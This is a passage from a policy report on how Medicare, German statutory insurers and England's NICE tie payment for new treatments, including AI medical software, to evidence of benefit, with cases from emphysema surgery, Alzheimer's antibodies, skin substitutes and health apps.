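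The patients who did best had emphysema mainly in the upper lobes of the lungs and a low capacity for exercise. Surgery roughly halved their risk of death. Such subgroup results can arise by chance, but longer follow-up supported this one. RT Magazine's *New results show that some severe emphysema patients continue to benefit* reports that the survival advantage remained after an average of 4.3 years, though this was in the same patients and not in a second trial.

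Medicare then began to cover the operation for patients who met criteria drawn from the trial, according to *National Emphysema Treatment Trial (NETT)*, a summary from the NIH's heart and lung institute (NHLBI). The criteria excluded the high-risk group but extended somewhat beyond the group that lived longer, to patients who could expect to breathe or move more easily.

Few patients have had the operation since. Medicare paid for only a few hundred in the first three years of coverage. This may be because few patients turned out to be suitable, or because the early deaths discouraged doctors and patients.

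If Medicare had kept refusing to pay, the patients who benefited would have gone without surgery. Paying for everyone would probably have led surgeons to keep operating on people in the high-risk group. The trial let Medicare treat the two groups differently, but coverage took about eight years to return after Medicare withdrew it.

### The record since 2005

Few later schemes have ended so neatly. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (Zeitler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every scheme since the programme formally began in 2005 and found 27. By 2022, CMS had lifted the study condition and kept national coverage for four of them, after 4 to 12 years: stents for narrowed neck arteries, implanted defibrillators to prevent sudden cardiac death, MRI scans for patients with implanted heart devices, and blood-derived products for wounds that will not heal. CMS withdrew the national determination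 for artificial hearts after 13 years and for home oxygen to treat cluster headaches after 10, leaving both decisions to its regional contractors. The other 21 schemes were still open, the oldest after 16 years.

CMS reports a slightly lower figure of three topics moved to full national coverage by August 2024. By then it had approved more than 120 studies, and 42 of them had generated evidence.

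Of the 23 schemes that had any study or registry attached, 20 had published at least some results. But published results did not reliably lead to a decision. Six trials of artificial hearts had public results, and CMS still dropped the national determination. Zeitler and colleagues compared the six schemes that had ended and found no design feature that distinguished those that won full coverage.

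The evidence condition on coverage of heart valve replacement through a catheter (TAVR) dates from 2012 and was still in place a decade later, even though the treatment had a few large manufacturers, many studies, published results and clear questions. In June 2026 CMS proposed to extend coverage to people whose severe valve disease causes no symptoms, but only if they enrol in an approved study (Susan Kelly, 2026, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*). Such schemes may last so long partly because the treatment keeps being extended to new groups of patients, for whom the old evidence is not enough.

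Money explains some of the differences. The makers of implanted defibrillators stood to gain a large new group of Medicare patients, and cardiologists wanted to know who should get the devices. The American College of Cardiology ran a national registry that collected data for more than 12 years. Hospitals had to enter the data separately from their normal work, so they had good reason to stop when CMS stopped requiring it for payment in 2018.

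Home oxygen for cluster headaches had no such backers. CMS agreed in 2011 to cover it within studies, but the treatment offered little profit and nobody proposed a study, so for ten years Medicare patients could not use the coverage. Zeitler and colleagues argue that CMS should settle who will fund and run the research before it ties coverage to a study. They also point out that companies hesitate to pay for a study when they do not know how long it must last, what result would count as success, or whether a bad result could end the coverage they already have.

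Conditional payment can also keep a doubtful product on the market long enough for studies to show that it works. Boston Scientific's Watchman, an implant intended to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, at first missed its main trial goal of matching standard blood thinners. The FDA approved it after further studies, and Zeitler and colleagues suggest that it might not have stayed on the market without Medicare's conditional coverage. The same arrangement could also keep a product on the market at Medicare's expense even if it is never shown to work.

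### The Alzheimer's antibodies

The programme's most disputed use began in June 2021, when the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA gave it accelerated approval without requiring proof that patients did better, because it judged that reducing amyloid would probably slow their decline.

CMS opened a review of the whole class of antibodies five weeks later. It stated at the outset, in CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet*, that it would not consider the cost of treatment. CMS (2022) reports that the review took in more than 10,000 comments and more than 250 peer-reviewed documents. The final decision, in April 2022, set two conditions according to the strength of the FDA's evidence, as CMS (2022) explains in its fact sheet:

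- If the FDA approved a drug because it changed a stand-in measure such as amyloid, Medicare would pay only within a randomised trial.
- If the FDA approved a drug on direct evidence that patients benefited, Medicare would pay within an approved comparative study, which could collect its data through a registry.

Studies under the second condition must address three questions. Does the drug meaningfully slow decline in ordinary community practice? Do its benefits and harms, including bleeding and swelling in the brain, depend on the patient, the doctor or the setting? How do those benefits and harms change over time?

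Pressure to lift the condition began before any drug had met the higher standard. In December 2022, the Alzheimer's Association, the main US patient charity for the disease, asked CMS to reconsider because of new trial results for a second antibody, lecanemab. It attached a statement from more than 200 researchers and other experts. CMS refused in February 2023. In its *Response to Alzheimer’s Association’s Request to Reconsider the Final National Coverage Determination* (2023), the agency wrote that patients could already get the drugs while the agency gathered evidence on how they worked in the Medicare population.

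Lecanemab received full FDA approval in July 2023, and CMS opened its own registry the same day. Cathy Kelly's *Broader Medicare Coverage For Leqembi Begins As CMS-Backed Registry Opens For Business* reports that this was the first time Medicare had made coverage of a fully approved drug depend on further evidence. Taking part in the registry is free. According to CMS's *Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer’s Disease (AD)*, the doctor's team submits data when treatment starts and then every six months for up to two years. In traditional Medicare, the patient pays 20% of the drug's approved price after the annual deductible.

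A registry this light may not answer all of CMS's questions, according to Pink Sheet's *Medicare’s Alzheimer’s Drug Registry*, a trade-press analysis of the data that doctors must submit. Alzheimer's patients decline with or without treatment, so records of treated patients alone cannot show how much a drug slowed the decline. They are better suited to the second question, since they can show which patients suffer the most bleeding or swelling. The registry is meant to enrol 8,680 people and finish in June 2029, according to a copy of its official entry in BiotechHunter's *Medicare Anti-Aβ mAb Coverage With Evidence Development (CED) Study*.

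The 2022 rule was still in force in August 2026, when Hodes and colleagues presented it to the federal advisory council on Alzheimer's. By then, CMS had approved four studies, including its own registry. The rule now applies to lecanemab and a third antibody, donanemab.

The same month, *Further data to address the Alzheimer's coverage with evidence development questions* (Boustani, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argued that the evidence now justified reopening the decision. Eight of the nine authors work for Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab, and the ninth has ties to it as an adviser or consultant. In Lilly's trial, patients who started donanemab early had a 27% lower risk of moving to the next stage of the disease than patients who first spent 18 months on placebo. After three years, the early starters also scored 1.2 points better on an 18-point scale of impairment than a matched group of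 untreated patients from another study. The second comparison is weaker because patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups.

The paper is less convincing on CMS's first question, about community practice. Boustani and colleagues found that patients in everyday care resemble trial patients in age and sex, and inferred that the trial results apply to everyday care. They acknowledge that both groups are less diverse in race and income than Medicare patients generally, and they did not expect reports on the everyday use of donanemab until late 2026. CMS therefore has some reason to wait, but the registry it is partly waiting for may not answer the question either.

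Opinions also differ on how much the drugs help, although the two here are compatible with the same trial results. *Alzheimer's Drugs Deserve a Second Opinion* (2026), an opinion piece from the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy centre, puts the slowing at about 30% and the delay in loss of function at five to six months after 18 months of treatment. *The next frontier for Alzheimer's drugs* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the benefits of existing drugs as limited and the side effects as potentially serious.

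### Rationing, unequal access and conditions that never end

Critics see the programme as a way to ration care, and *Façade of Evidence* (Peschin, Farber and Trinh, 2023) also argues that it worsens inequity. Peschin heads the Alliance for Aging Research, an advocacy group, and Farber and Trinh are lawyers in the FDA and life sciences practice at King & Spalding. CMS replies that the condition generally widens access, because it applies to treatments that would otherwise fail the "reasonable and necessary" test.

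Who is right depends on what Medicare would have done without the condition. Before the lung trial, Medicare did not pay for the surgery, so patients who entered the trial gained a chance of treatment. But Medicare ordinarily pays for drugs with full FDA approval, so the registry is probably an added restriction for lecanemab and donanemab.

The complaint about unequal access also has some support. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center argue that many patients, particularly in rural areas, have no nearby doctor who takes part in a registry. Among patients in traditional Medicare who received the antibodies between 2021 and 2023, 89% were non-Hispanic white, compared with 82% of older Medicare patients overall. Only 1% also qualified for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, compared with 8.8% overall. However, treatment also requires specialists, repeated scans, regular infusions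 and a 20% share of the bill, which could exclude poorer and rural patients even if CMS dropped the registry.

The condition has also affected patients outside Medicare. Wilcox (2026), in *Biden-Era Policy Drives Alzheimer’s Drug Coverage Denials*, writes that nine private insurers class the antibodies as experimental or investigational and cite Medicare's study requirement as the reason. Wilcox, who co-founded Patients Rising, a group that campaigns for access to treatments, does not name the insurers. In the one refusal described in detail, the insurer gave a different reason, that the drug was not medically necessary. The claim is still plausible, because continuing research counts against a treatment under exclusions like Premera's.

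The record that Zeitler and colleagues compiled supports the complaint that the conditions rarely end. When a scheme stalls, they write, either patients are missing a treatment that works or Medicare is paying for one that harms them. CMS did end one condition in October 2023, when it dropped a ten-year-old rule limiting coverage of amyloid brain scans to clinical trials. Citeline's *CMS Expects 'Consistent' Coverage Of Amyloid PET Scans Even Without National Standard* attributes the change to the new antibodies, which made the scans more important.

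A bipartisan Senate bill would have capped such conditions at four years for breakthrough technologies, according to Citeline's *Medicare Coverage With Evidence Development Mandate Expires After Four Years*. A fixed limit would give companies the predictability they want, but the evidence might still be missing when the four years end. If full coverage followed automatically, a company with a weak product would benefit from letting its study run late. CMS's milestones avoid that problem, but only if CMS is willing to act when a sponsor misses them.

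### The 2024 pathway for new devices

In August 2024, CMS also opened a route called Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies (TCET), which is meant to settle the research plan before a device goes on sale. It is voluntary and limited to FDA-designated breakthrough devices. The manufacturer nominates its device about a year before it expects the FDA's decision. CMS reviews the published evidence and tells the company what is missing, and the company proposes a plan to fill the gaps once the device is in use. CMS aims to finish a national coverage determination within six months of FDA authorisation.

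This addresses several of the complaints from Zeitler and colleagues. The company learns early what CMS wants to know, and the studies in its plan have set start and end dates. Medicare patients can get the device while the studies run. CMS's proposed RAPID pathway would start discussions between the company and CMS even earlier.

But CMS expects to accept only up to five devices a year through the 2024 pathway. In Sexton and colleagues' study, about 16 devices a year needed new coverage. Not all of those would have qualified as breakthroughs, but five places would still leave many manufacturers with the older, slower process.

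### Why the lung trial worked

Medicare had unusual power over lung surgery because most people with severe emphysema are old enough for Medicare. When it stopped paying for the surgery, most candidates had no other insurer to turn to. In the transplant dispute, by contrast, each insurer's refusal had less effect once a competitor paid.

Few patients could afford the operation themselves, which also made the trial the main way to get it. The expense gave Medicare a reason to help organise the research, since it faced large bills for an operation that might not work. The payer and the seller both had less at stake with a cheap treatment such as home oxygen.

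The trial's main outcomes, deaths and how much exercise patients could do, were hard to dispute, and CMS could turn the results into rules about who should have surgery. In the Alzheimer's dispute, the two sides can agree on a difference of about one point on an 18-point scale and still disagree about whether it matters to a patient.

Finally, the treatment stayed much the same throughout the trial, so results from patients who enrolled at the start still applied to patients in 2003. Even drug treatments can change. In 2025, a year after donanemab's approval, its US label switched to a more gradual dosing schedule. Boustani and colleagues report that the new schedule cut the rate of brain swelling at 24 weeks from 24% to 14%, so safety data from the old schedule now overstate the risk of one of the harms CMS asked about. An AI product could go through many versions during a five-year trial.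 Most AI developers also have no single customer as important to them as Medicare was to lung surgeons.

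## How often do payers hold to their own evidence standards?

Breast cancer transplants and lung surgery are unusually well-documented cases, but they suggest opposite answers. To look for a general pattern, researchers at Tufts Medical Center in Boston built a database of Medicare's national coverage determinations that records what evidence CMS had and what it decided.

### National decisions from 1999 to 2013

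The group's best-known analysis covers 213 decisions between February 1999 and August 2012. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Medicare raises bar for covering medical technologies*, 126 were favourable, 74 were not, and 13 offered coverage with evidence development. CMS granted coverage without a study condition in about 59% of cases. The count omits applicants who withdrew after early talks with CMS, and their evidence was probably weaker. This may help explain why the rate seems lenient for a process that mostly handles expensive or doubtful treatments.

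*Medicare is scrutinizing evidence more tightly for national coverage determinations* (2015) reports that decisions from 2008 to 2012 were twenty times less likely to be favourable than those from 1999 to early 2002, after adjusting for the strength of the evidence and other known influences. The study used logistic regression, so the figure almost certainly compares odds, not probabilities. If so, a treatment with an 80% chance of coverage in 2000 would have had about a 17% chance a decade later with the same evidence. That is still a very large drop, and it means CMS applied the unchanged words "reasonable and necessary" much more strictly at the end of the period than at the start.

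The adjustment may be imperfect. If CMS was reviewing more doubtful treatments by 2008, in ways the database did not capture, some of its apparent strictness would be due to those treatments rather than a stricter standard. The researchers suggested that CMS may have become better at assessing evidence. Their results give this some support, because coverage came to depend more closely on whether clinical studies agreed with one another and whether clinical guidelines recommended the treatment.

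Clinical guidelines are a shaky evidence standard. *Levels of Evidence Supporting Recommendations in Gastroenterology* found that 52% of the guideline statements in that specialty were strong recommendations, but high-level evidence supported only 13% of the recommendations. A payer that follows guidelines can therefore be relying mostly on expert opinion without realizing it.

*Changing Face of Medicare's National Coverage Determinations for Technology* (Chambers, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2016) extends the analysis to the end of 2013 and covers the reasons CMS gave. Over time, CMS objected more often that studies had not measured relevant outcomes or that their results might not apply to Medicare's patients. It became less likely to limit coverage to particular groups of patients and more likely to require a study.

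CMS has since become much less active. The 213 decisions average roughly 16 a year, compared with three or four new reviews a year from 2018 to 2021. The two counts may define a decision differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

### Treatments that nobody reviews

National determinations deal with only a small share of what Medicare pays for, several hundred items and services in all, according to *Coverage of New Medical Technologies in Medicare*, a policy statement from AARP, the American organisation for older people. Regional contractors decide the rest, by local rule or claim by claim.

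For most treatments, no one at Medicare has formally asked whether the evidence is good enough. A treatment can enter ordinary use without meeting any evidence standard if it is too cheap, or spreads too quietly, to attract attention. Any figure for how often Medicare upholds its standard therefore covers only the treatments that somebody chose to question.

### Laws that require payment

Sometimes a payer cannot legally refuse coverage. The Social Security Act requires Medicare to pay for cancer drugs for uses the FDA never approved, if one of several recognised compendia supports the use. Compendia are reference works on drugs, mostly from private publishers. Congress wrote this requirement in 1993, when insurers were often refusing such uses as experimental. It gives cancer patients quicker access to new uses of old drugs, but it also lets the compendia's editors, rather than the payer,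 decide how much evidence is enough.

Medicaid, run jointly by the federal government and the states, has even less freedom to refuse drugs. If a manufacturer agrees to pay rebates to Medicaid, every state must cover nearly all of its FDA-approved drugs. States can require approval in advance and steer doctors towards preferred drugs, but they generally cannot exclude a drug because its evidence is weak. Massachusetts asked for permission to exclude such drugs in 2017, partly because the FDA was approving some drugs on stand-in measures of benefit. CMS refused in 2018, saying it would allow the exclusions only if the state gave up the federal rebates, which were worth far more than the exclusions would have saved.

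The law also limits what Medicare may do about price. AARP notes that federal courts have in at least some cases stopped CMS from paying only for the cheapest of several drugs that work equally well. CMS can refuse a treatment that lacks evidence more easily than it can refuse to pay extra for one that is no better than the alternatives.

### Skin substitutes

CMS had clear legal power over skin substitutes and still did not hold to an evidence standard. These products, many made from human placenta, cover wounds that will not heal, such as diabetic foot ulcers. Most reached the market through FDA processes much less rigorous than those for biologics, the class of medicines that includes vaccines and antibodies. Yet Medicare paid for them as if they were biologics, according to the HHS inspector general's report *Medicare Part B Payment Trends for Skin Substitutes Raise Major Concerns* (2025).

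Each product had its own billing code. In doctors' offices and patients' homes, Medicare generally paid the manufacturer's reported average sales price plus 6%. Doctors therefore earned more by using more expensive products, and more still if the manufacturer gave the practice a discount. *Reining in Medicare Spending on Skin Substitutes*, a 2026 dermatology article, cites an earlier report that attributed much of the growth to a 2023 change at CMS that made billing codes easier to obtain. A rush of new and increasingly expensive products followed. By the article's figures, treating one surgical wound with placental products could cost $6,000 to $210,000, compared with $120 to $480 for letting it heal by itself with clinic visits.

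KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), from a health policy research group, traces the growth in claims data for traditional Medicare, the part that the government runs directly:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on skin substitutes | $509.6 million | $10.3 billion |
| Patients treated | about 60,900 | about 98,000 |
| Average price per service | $2,300 | $21,200 |

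Spending in the first half of 2025 alone was $7.7 billion. *Reforming Medicare Payment for Skin Substitutes* (Zeitouni, Hu and colleagues) starts from a lower figure of $250 million in 2019, apparently because it counts fewer treatment settings, and so reports a rise of more than 40-fold instead of 20-fold. Price accounts for most of the increase on either estimate.

Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with Medicare, covered more than half of all Medicare patients. The inspector general found that they used only a fraction as many skin substitutes as traditional Medicare and spent only a fraction as much on them. The report does not explain why, and the two groups of patients may differ, but Medicare Advantage plans routinely require approval before treatment and traditional Medicare rarely does.

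In November 2024, Medicare's regional contractors issued final local coverage rules for skin substitutes used on diabetic foot ulcers and venous leg ulcers. The contractors judged the published evidence for each product separately, and fewer than 20 of more than 150 products would have kept their coverage for foot ulcers. The rules were due to start in February 2025, but CMS postponed them to April and then to January 1, 2026. The contractors withdrew them on December 24, 2025, eight days before they were due to start. CMS's notice, *Final Local Coverage Determinations (LCDs) for Certain Skin Substitutes Withdrawn* (2025), gives no reason for the withdrawal and refers readers to CMS's separate changes to payment.

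Under those changes, Medicare has paid a flat rate of about $127 per square centimetre for most skin substitutes since January 2026, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expected the new rate to cut spending in 2026 by $19.6 billion, or nearly 90%. That saving is almost twice what Medicare spent on skin substitutes in 2024, so CMS must have assumed that spending would otherwise have kept climbing. HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, reports that CMS has proposed the same rate for 2027 and that a judge dismissed a manufacturers' lawsuit because they had not first exhausted their other remedies.

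The cut seems to have had its intended effect. Organogenesis, one of the manufacturers, reported that its product revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 70% lower than a year earlier (Wallace, 2026, *Organogenesis Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). Its managers had expected the market to recover faster.

But Medicare still covers the same range of skin substitutes as before. A manufacturer that has paid for good trials receives the same $127 as one with no trials. ClearHealthCosts (2025), a journalism site, quotes a prediction that expensive, ineffective products would leave the market. The flat rate can push out expensive products, but one that is cheap to make and does nothing can remain profitable. Contractors can still refuse individual claims under older rules, as BDO's *CMS Withdraws Prominent LCD for Skin Substitutes* explains, but those refusals depend more on the patient's records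 than on trials of the product.

CMS may have made a reasonable choice. Price was the main problem, fraud was common, and a national rate was quicker and harder to evade than hundreds of product reviews. But the rate solved the budget problem without addressing the lack of evidence. A large buyer of AI products could likewise use its bargaining power to get a discount without learning anything about their safety.

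### Refusing care that works

Payers also sometimes refuse treatments they should cover. In 2022 the inspector general reported that 13% of a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage plans had refused to authorise met Medicare's coverage rules. Traditional Medicare would probably have paid for them. Some plans had applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules.

Appeals point to a similar problem. Medicare Advantage plans refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12% of those refusals, and the plans reversed themselves in more than 80% of the appeals. That rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some win because the doctor supplies a missing document. The plans reversed just under 10% of all refusals, which is not far from the inspector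 general's 13%. Some of the refusals that nobody appealed would almost certainly have been reversed too.

Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most privately insured patients can appeal a refusal based on medical judgment, including a ruling that a treatment is experimental, to an independent reviewer, whose decision binds the insurer. In California, roughly seven in ten patients who apply to the state's independent review programme get the treatment they wanted, counting cases in which the insurer reverses its refusal before the review ends.

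Most of these disputes are about whether a particular patient needs an accepted treatment, so they are weak evidence of how often payers misjudge unproven ones. They do help explain why patients distrust refusals of every kind. A payer saves money by refusing coverage, and the patient cannot easily tell whether the decision was based on evidence or cost. In polling cited by KFF, 69% of insured adults called advance approval a burden, and 34% called it their biggest burden in getting care, apart from cost.

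Since January 2026, CMS has been testing advance approval for selected services, including skin substitutes, in six states through a programme called WISeR. Private companies use AI to review the requests and can receive a share of the savings from the care they refuse. CMS requires a human clinician to look at a request before the company refuses it, audits the decisions, and can penalise companies for improper refusals. But the companies still have a financial reason to refuse care, which doctors' groups and members of Congress objected to before the programme began.

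Insurers also do not always require the same evidence for their own tools that they require from others. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026) reports that many insurers neither document the accuracy of the AI models they use nor test them for bias. Such an insurer would find it awkward to reject someone else's AI product for lack of evidence.

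### What protects a refusal

Published criteria help only if they bind someone. The Blue Cross criteria had no effect in the *Pirozzi* transplant case because the patient's contract never mentioned them. The skin substitute rules were public, specific and open to comment, but they were dropped because CMS stopped supporting them.

How well a Medicare refusal holds up on appeal depends heavily on whether the policy behind it is national or local. When a patient appeals a refused claim, the administrative law judge must follow a national determination. The judge must give substantial deference to a local one, but can depart from it by giving reasons. CMS can therefore expect a national refusal to survive thousands of individual appeals, whereas a regional contractor or a private insurer may have to defend the same judgment repeatedly. A patient can challenge a national determination itself,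 but a separate appeals board hears that case and reviews the record behind the policy, so one well-documented decision can settle the matter for everyone.

Outside review protects payers as well as patients. A payer whose refusals go to reviewers with no stake in the savings will lose some cases, but when it wins, it has a good answer to the charge of greed. The trustees in the *Hasty* transplant case had that answer because they had sought an outside opinion.

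Most deployers of AI would need less protection than this. A bank that rejects a product for lack of safety evidence doesn't have to explain its decision to the developer, and it gives up whatever the product would have earned or saved, so nobody is likely to accuse it of profiting from the refusal. Government agencies, however, usually have to follow procurement law, and a developer that loses a contract can challenge the decision, so an agency would need to put its evidence requirements in the tender before any bids arrive.

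## How have health payers treated AI products?

Health payers have been making coverage decisions about AI for several years, so they have already tried part of the proposal. Most of these decisions have been about whether a tool helps patients or how much to pay for it, and few have been about whether it is safe.

### Getting a code and a price in the United States

An American doctor or hospital that wants separate payment for using an AI tool first needs a billing code. The American Medical Association issues most of these codes. A new tool usually starts with a temporary code, which lets payers track its use but leaves each payer to decide whether to pay. To get a permanent code, a tool needs any FDA clearance the law requires, published evidence that it works, and use by many practitioners across the country. The last condition is hard for makers to meet because hospitals are slow to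 adopt a tool that brings in no money.

A billing code does not guarantee payment. Medicare pays hospitals a flat sum for most inpatient stays, based largely on the diagnosis, so a hospital that uses an AI tool normally absorbs the cost. The main exception is the new technology add-on payment, a temporary supplement for costly new products.

In 2020, CMS approved the first such payment for AI software, up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's ContaCT. ContaCT analyses CT scans of the brain's arteries and alerts a specialist's phone if it finds signs of a blocked large vessel. CMS accepted the argument that faster alerts lead to faster treatment, which matters greatly in stroke. In 2023, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues reported a randomised trial at four Houston-area hospitals in which Viz.ai's software shortened the wait for clot removal by about 11 minutes. The trial confirmed that the software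 sped up treatment, which was one step in the plausible reasoning Medicare had already accepted when it agreed to pay.

Few other tools were billed regularly by then. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) noted that the FDA had approved more than 500 medical AI devices and set out to count how often doctors used them. They searched about 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for the codes of 16 AI procedures, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Rapid growth of medical artificial intelligence technology usage identified from insurance claims*. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), had more than 10,000 claims each. Wu and colleagues also found that AI use was much more likely in metropolitan areas, higher-income areas and areas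 with an academic medical centre.

Unlike most medical AI, these two leading uses each give the doctor a separate test result, which is easy to bill for. Most AI in radiology helps a doctor read a scan that the payer already covers, and it has no billing code of its own. Wu and colleagues could not see those tools in the claims, so their study shows how rarely insurers paid separately for AI, but not how rarely hospitals used it. Use has grown since the study began. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* draws on Medicare claims through 2023. The data vendor MedScout concluded in November that reimbursement determines which imaging AI tools come into wide use, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

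### Medicare's payment rules for 2026 and 2027

CMS has struggled to decide how much to pay for algorithms. Its outpatient payment system groups services that use similar amounts of staff time, equipment and supplies. Running an algorithm on one more scan uses almost none of these, and hospitals may buy the software by subscription, by licence or per use. In July 2025, CMS asked the public how it should pay for such software, and for 2026 it kept its existing mix of rates.

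In July 2026, CMS proposed interim rules for software that analyses patient data to support clinical decisions, which it now calls "software as a medical service". The proposal would give 36 billing codes this label, according to Auble (2026) in *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. CMS would move 21 of them into payment groups meant for new technology, at roughly their 2026 rates. The list includes automated analysis of retinal images, blood-flow estimates from heart scans and software that predicts fractures. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026) calls the arrangement a "structured holding pen" while CMS works out a lasting method. In early November, CMS issued the final outpatient rule, which softened several contested changes but left them largely intact, as Muoio (2026) reports in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule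 brings hospitals little relief on 340B*.

The July proposal addresses price and classification, and would not make payment for a tool depend on new evidence that patients benefit. But CMS raised a concern about per-click fees. If a hospital pays the maker for each use and Medicare pays the hospital for each use, the hospital and the maker may both earn more when the software is run more often. Medicare had a similar problem with skin substitutes, where doctors earned more by choosing more expensive products.

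The rules for inpatients are becoming stricter about evidence. Since 2020, devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation have been able to get the add-on payment without showing that they improve on existing treatment. That route accounted for 16 of the 19 add-on payments newly approved for 2027, according to Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*. From fiscal 2028, every applicant must show "substantial clinical improvement". However, products that had the designation by the end of September 2026 can use the old route for two more years if they reach the market in time.

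MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, supported the change, arguing that Medicare should not pay extra for technologies not yet proven to improve outcomes. Another commenter cited research on the studies behind breakthrough devices that received a similar outpatient payment from 2017 to 2023. More than a third of those studies missed all of their main effectiveness goals, and half of those goals relied on stand-in measures.

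Manufacturers replied that the new test is impractical. A device cleared through section 510(k), often without a clinical trial, counts as new for only two or three years. Within that time, the maker would have to run a comparative study, publish it and apply. The objection is serious for AI because most AI devices reach the market through 510(k). CMS answered that it accepts many kinds of evidence, and that Medicare still covers products that don't receive the add-on payment, as part of its ordinary payment for the hospital's service.

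That answer also shows that the refusal is mild. A hospital that thinks an AI tool will save time or prevent expensive complications can still buy it without the add-on subsidy. Losing the add-on therefore puts less pressure on the maker than an outright refusal to cover a drug would.

AI companies still value the add-on payment. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that Aidoc announced in August that CMS would make the payment for software that checks body CT scans for a broad set of urgent findings and moves the affected patients up the queue.

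### Germany's trial period for health apps

Germany gives makers of health apps a deadline for producing evidence. Doctors can prescribe apps from an official directory for conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity, and the statutory health insurers, which cover most of the population, must pay for them. The regulator, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, has three months to review an application for listing. It checks data protection, technical quality and ease of use, and whether the app has a "positive care effect", which can be a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients receive care.

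A lower-risk app can enter the directory provisionally before its maker has proved that effect. The maker then has 12 months to finish a study, which can be extended to 24, and insurers pay for the app in the meantime. If the study fails, the regulator is supposed to remove the app. Makers of higher-risk apps must prove the benefit before their apps can enter. Makers must also report significant changes to any listed app.

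The national association of statutory insurers publishes the official results each year. According to the latest report from GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), 74 apps had entered the directory by the end of 2025:

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later permanent | 34 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Removed | 16 |

Of the 50 apps that finished their trial period in Germany, about two-thirds gained permanent coverage and one-third failed. One in five of those that passed had their original use restricted. By comparison, Medicare had closed only six of its 27 evidence schemes in about 17 years. Germany has reached far more decisions in far less time, probably because its rules set a deadline for evidence and specify what happens if it is missed. Testing an app is also quicker and cheaper than testing a heart valve.

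The scheme seems to have produced trials. The *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026), from the industry body Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, cites an analysis which found that the makers of all permanently listed apps had submitted randomised controlled trials. Most AI devices have less evidence than that. A common weakness of such trials is that patients know whether they have the app, which can influence how they rate their own symptoms.

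The insurers nevertheless want to abolish provisional listing because of its cost. A maker can set its own price for the first year, whether or not it has proved any benefit. These prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40 and averaged €544 in the latest year. Prices negotiated later average €227 per quarter. The insurers calculate that first-year prices have cost them €56 million more than the negotiated average would have, and they have no right to recover the difference. That includes almost €8 million for apps that the regulator later removed.

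From the thirteenth month, makers must repay the difference between their own price and the negotiated price, or usually the whole payment if the app fails. The money can be hard to collect because nine makers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025. GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that more than €25 million in repayments for removed apps is at risk.

The worst case was sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. The regulator provisionally added it to the directory in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later for lack of proven benefit. The maker sued, and a court ordered the regulator to relist the app while the case continued. Insurers therefore paid €690 per prescription for more than three years, during which the company became insolvent. A higher court's ruling led to the app's final removal in January 2026, with more than €10 million in possible repayments outstanding. As in the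 American transplant cases, a court required insurers to keep covering a treatment after an official review had found the evidence inadequate.

These figures come from the organisation that negotiates prices for the insurers, so it has an interest in making the makers' prices look excessive. BVMed, an association of device makers, calls the organisation's conclusion on prices one-sided and points to unclear or very high evidence requirements. Some prices may also reflect the cost of the required study, but that would not explain why insurers should pay them for apps that fail.

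Provisional listing can also make it hard to tell tested products from untested ones. GKV-Spitzenverband complains that some makers advertise "clinically confirmed effectiveness" while their apps are still on trial. Patients and doctors may reasonably assume that anything in an official directory works.

It is unclear how many of the 74 apps use AI. Nearly half are for mental illness, and many of these guide patients through exercises from established therapies, which does not require AI. The results are therefore better evidence about deadlines and conditional payment for software in general than about AI. Germany does distinguish AI in its price rules, which cap what insurers pay for many apps before a price is negotiated but exempt apps whose main function relies on AI.

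### Two decisions by NICE

England's NICE has assessed AI products through early value assessments, which are quick reviews of promising technologies with little evidence. NICE can allow the NHS to use a product while its maker gathers the missing evidence, or recommend the product only for research. It has done both with software that reads X-rays.

In September 2023, NICE considered 14 products that analyse chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. They were meant for people whose family doctor had referred them for an X-ray, with a radiologist or radiographer reviewing the software's findings. NICE's reviewers looked for studies of such patients that compared clinicians who used the software with clinicians who did not, and found none. The software might miss cancers, or lead to unnecessary CT scans for healthy people and a longer wait for everyone else. NICE recommended more research before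 the NHS used it for this purpose. Hospitals that already used it could continue if they evaluated the results.

In January 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use four AI products that help detect broken bones on X-rays in urgent care. Clinicians there miss a fracture in an estimated 3% to 10% of cases. Studies suggested that clinicians found more fractures with the software and did not make more wrong diagnoses. NICE also judged the risk low because a clinician would still examine every image. The makers must collect further evidence while the NHS uses the products.

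NICE asked for stronger evidence where errors were likely to do more harm and be harder to correct. It had studies of clinicians using the fracture software, and a radiologist's later report often catches an early mistake. A cancer missed on a chest X-ray may go unnoticed for months. Human review alone does not explain the different decisions, because a human reads the image in both cases.

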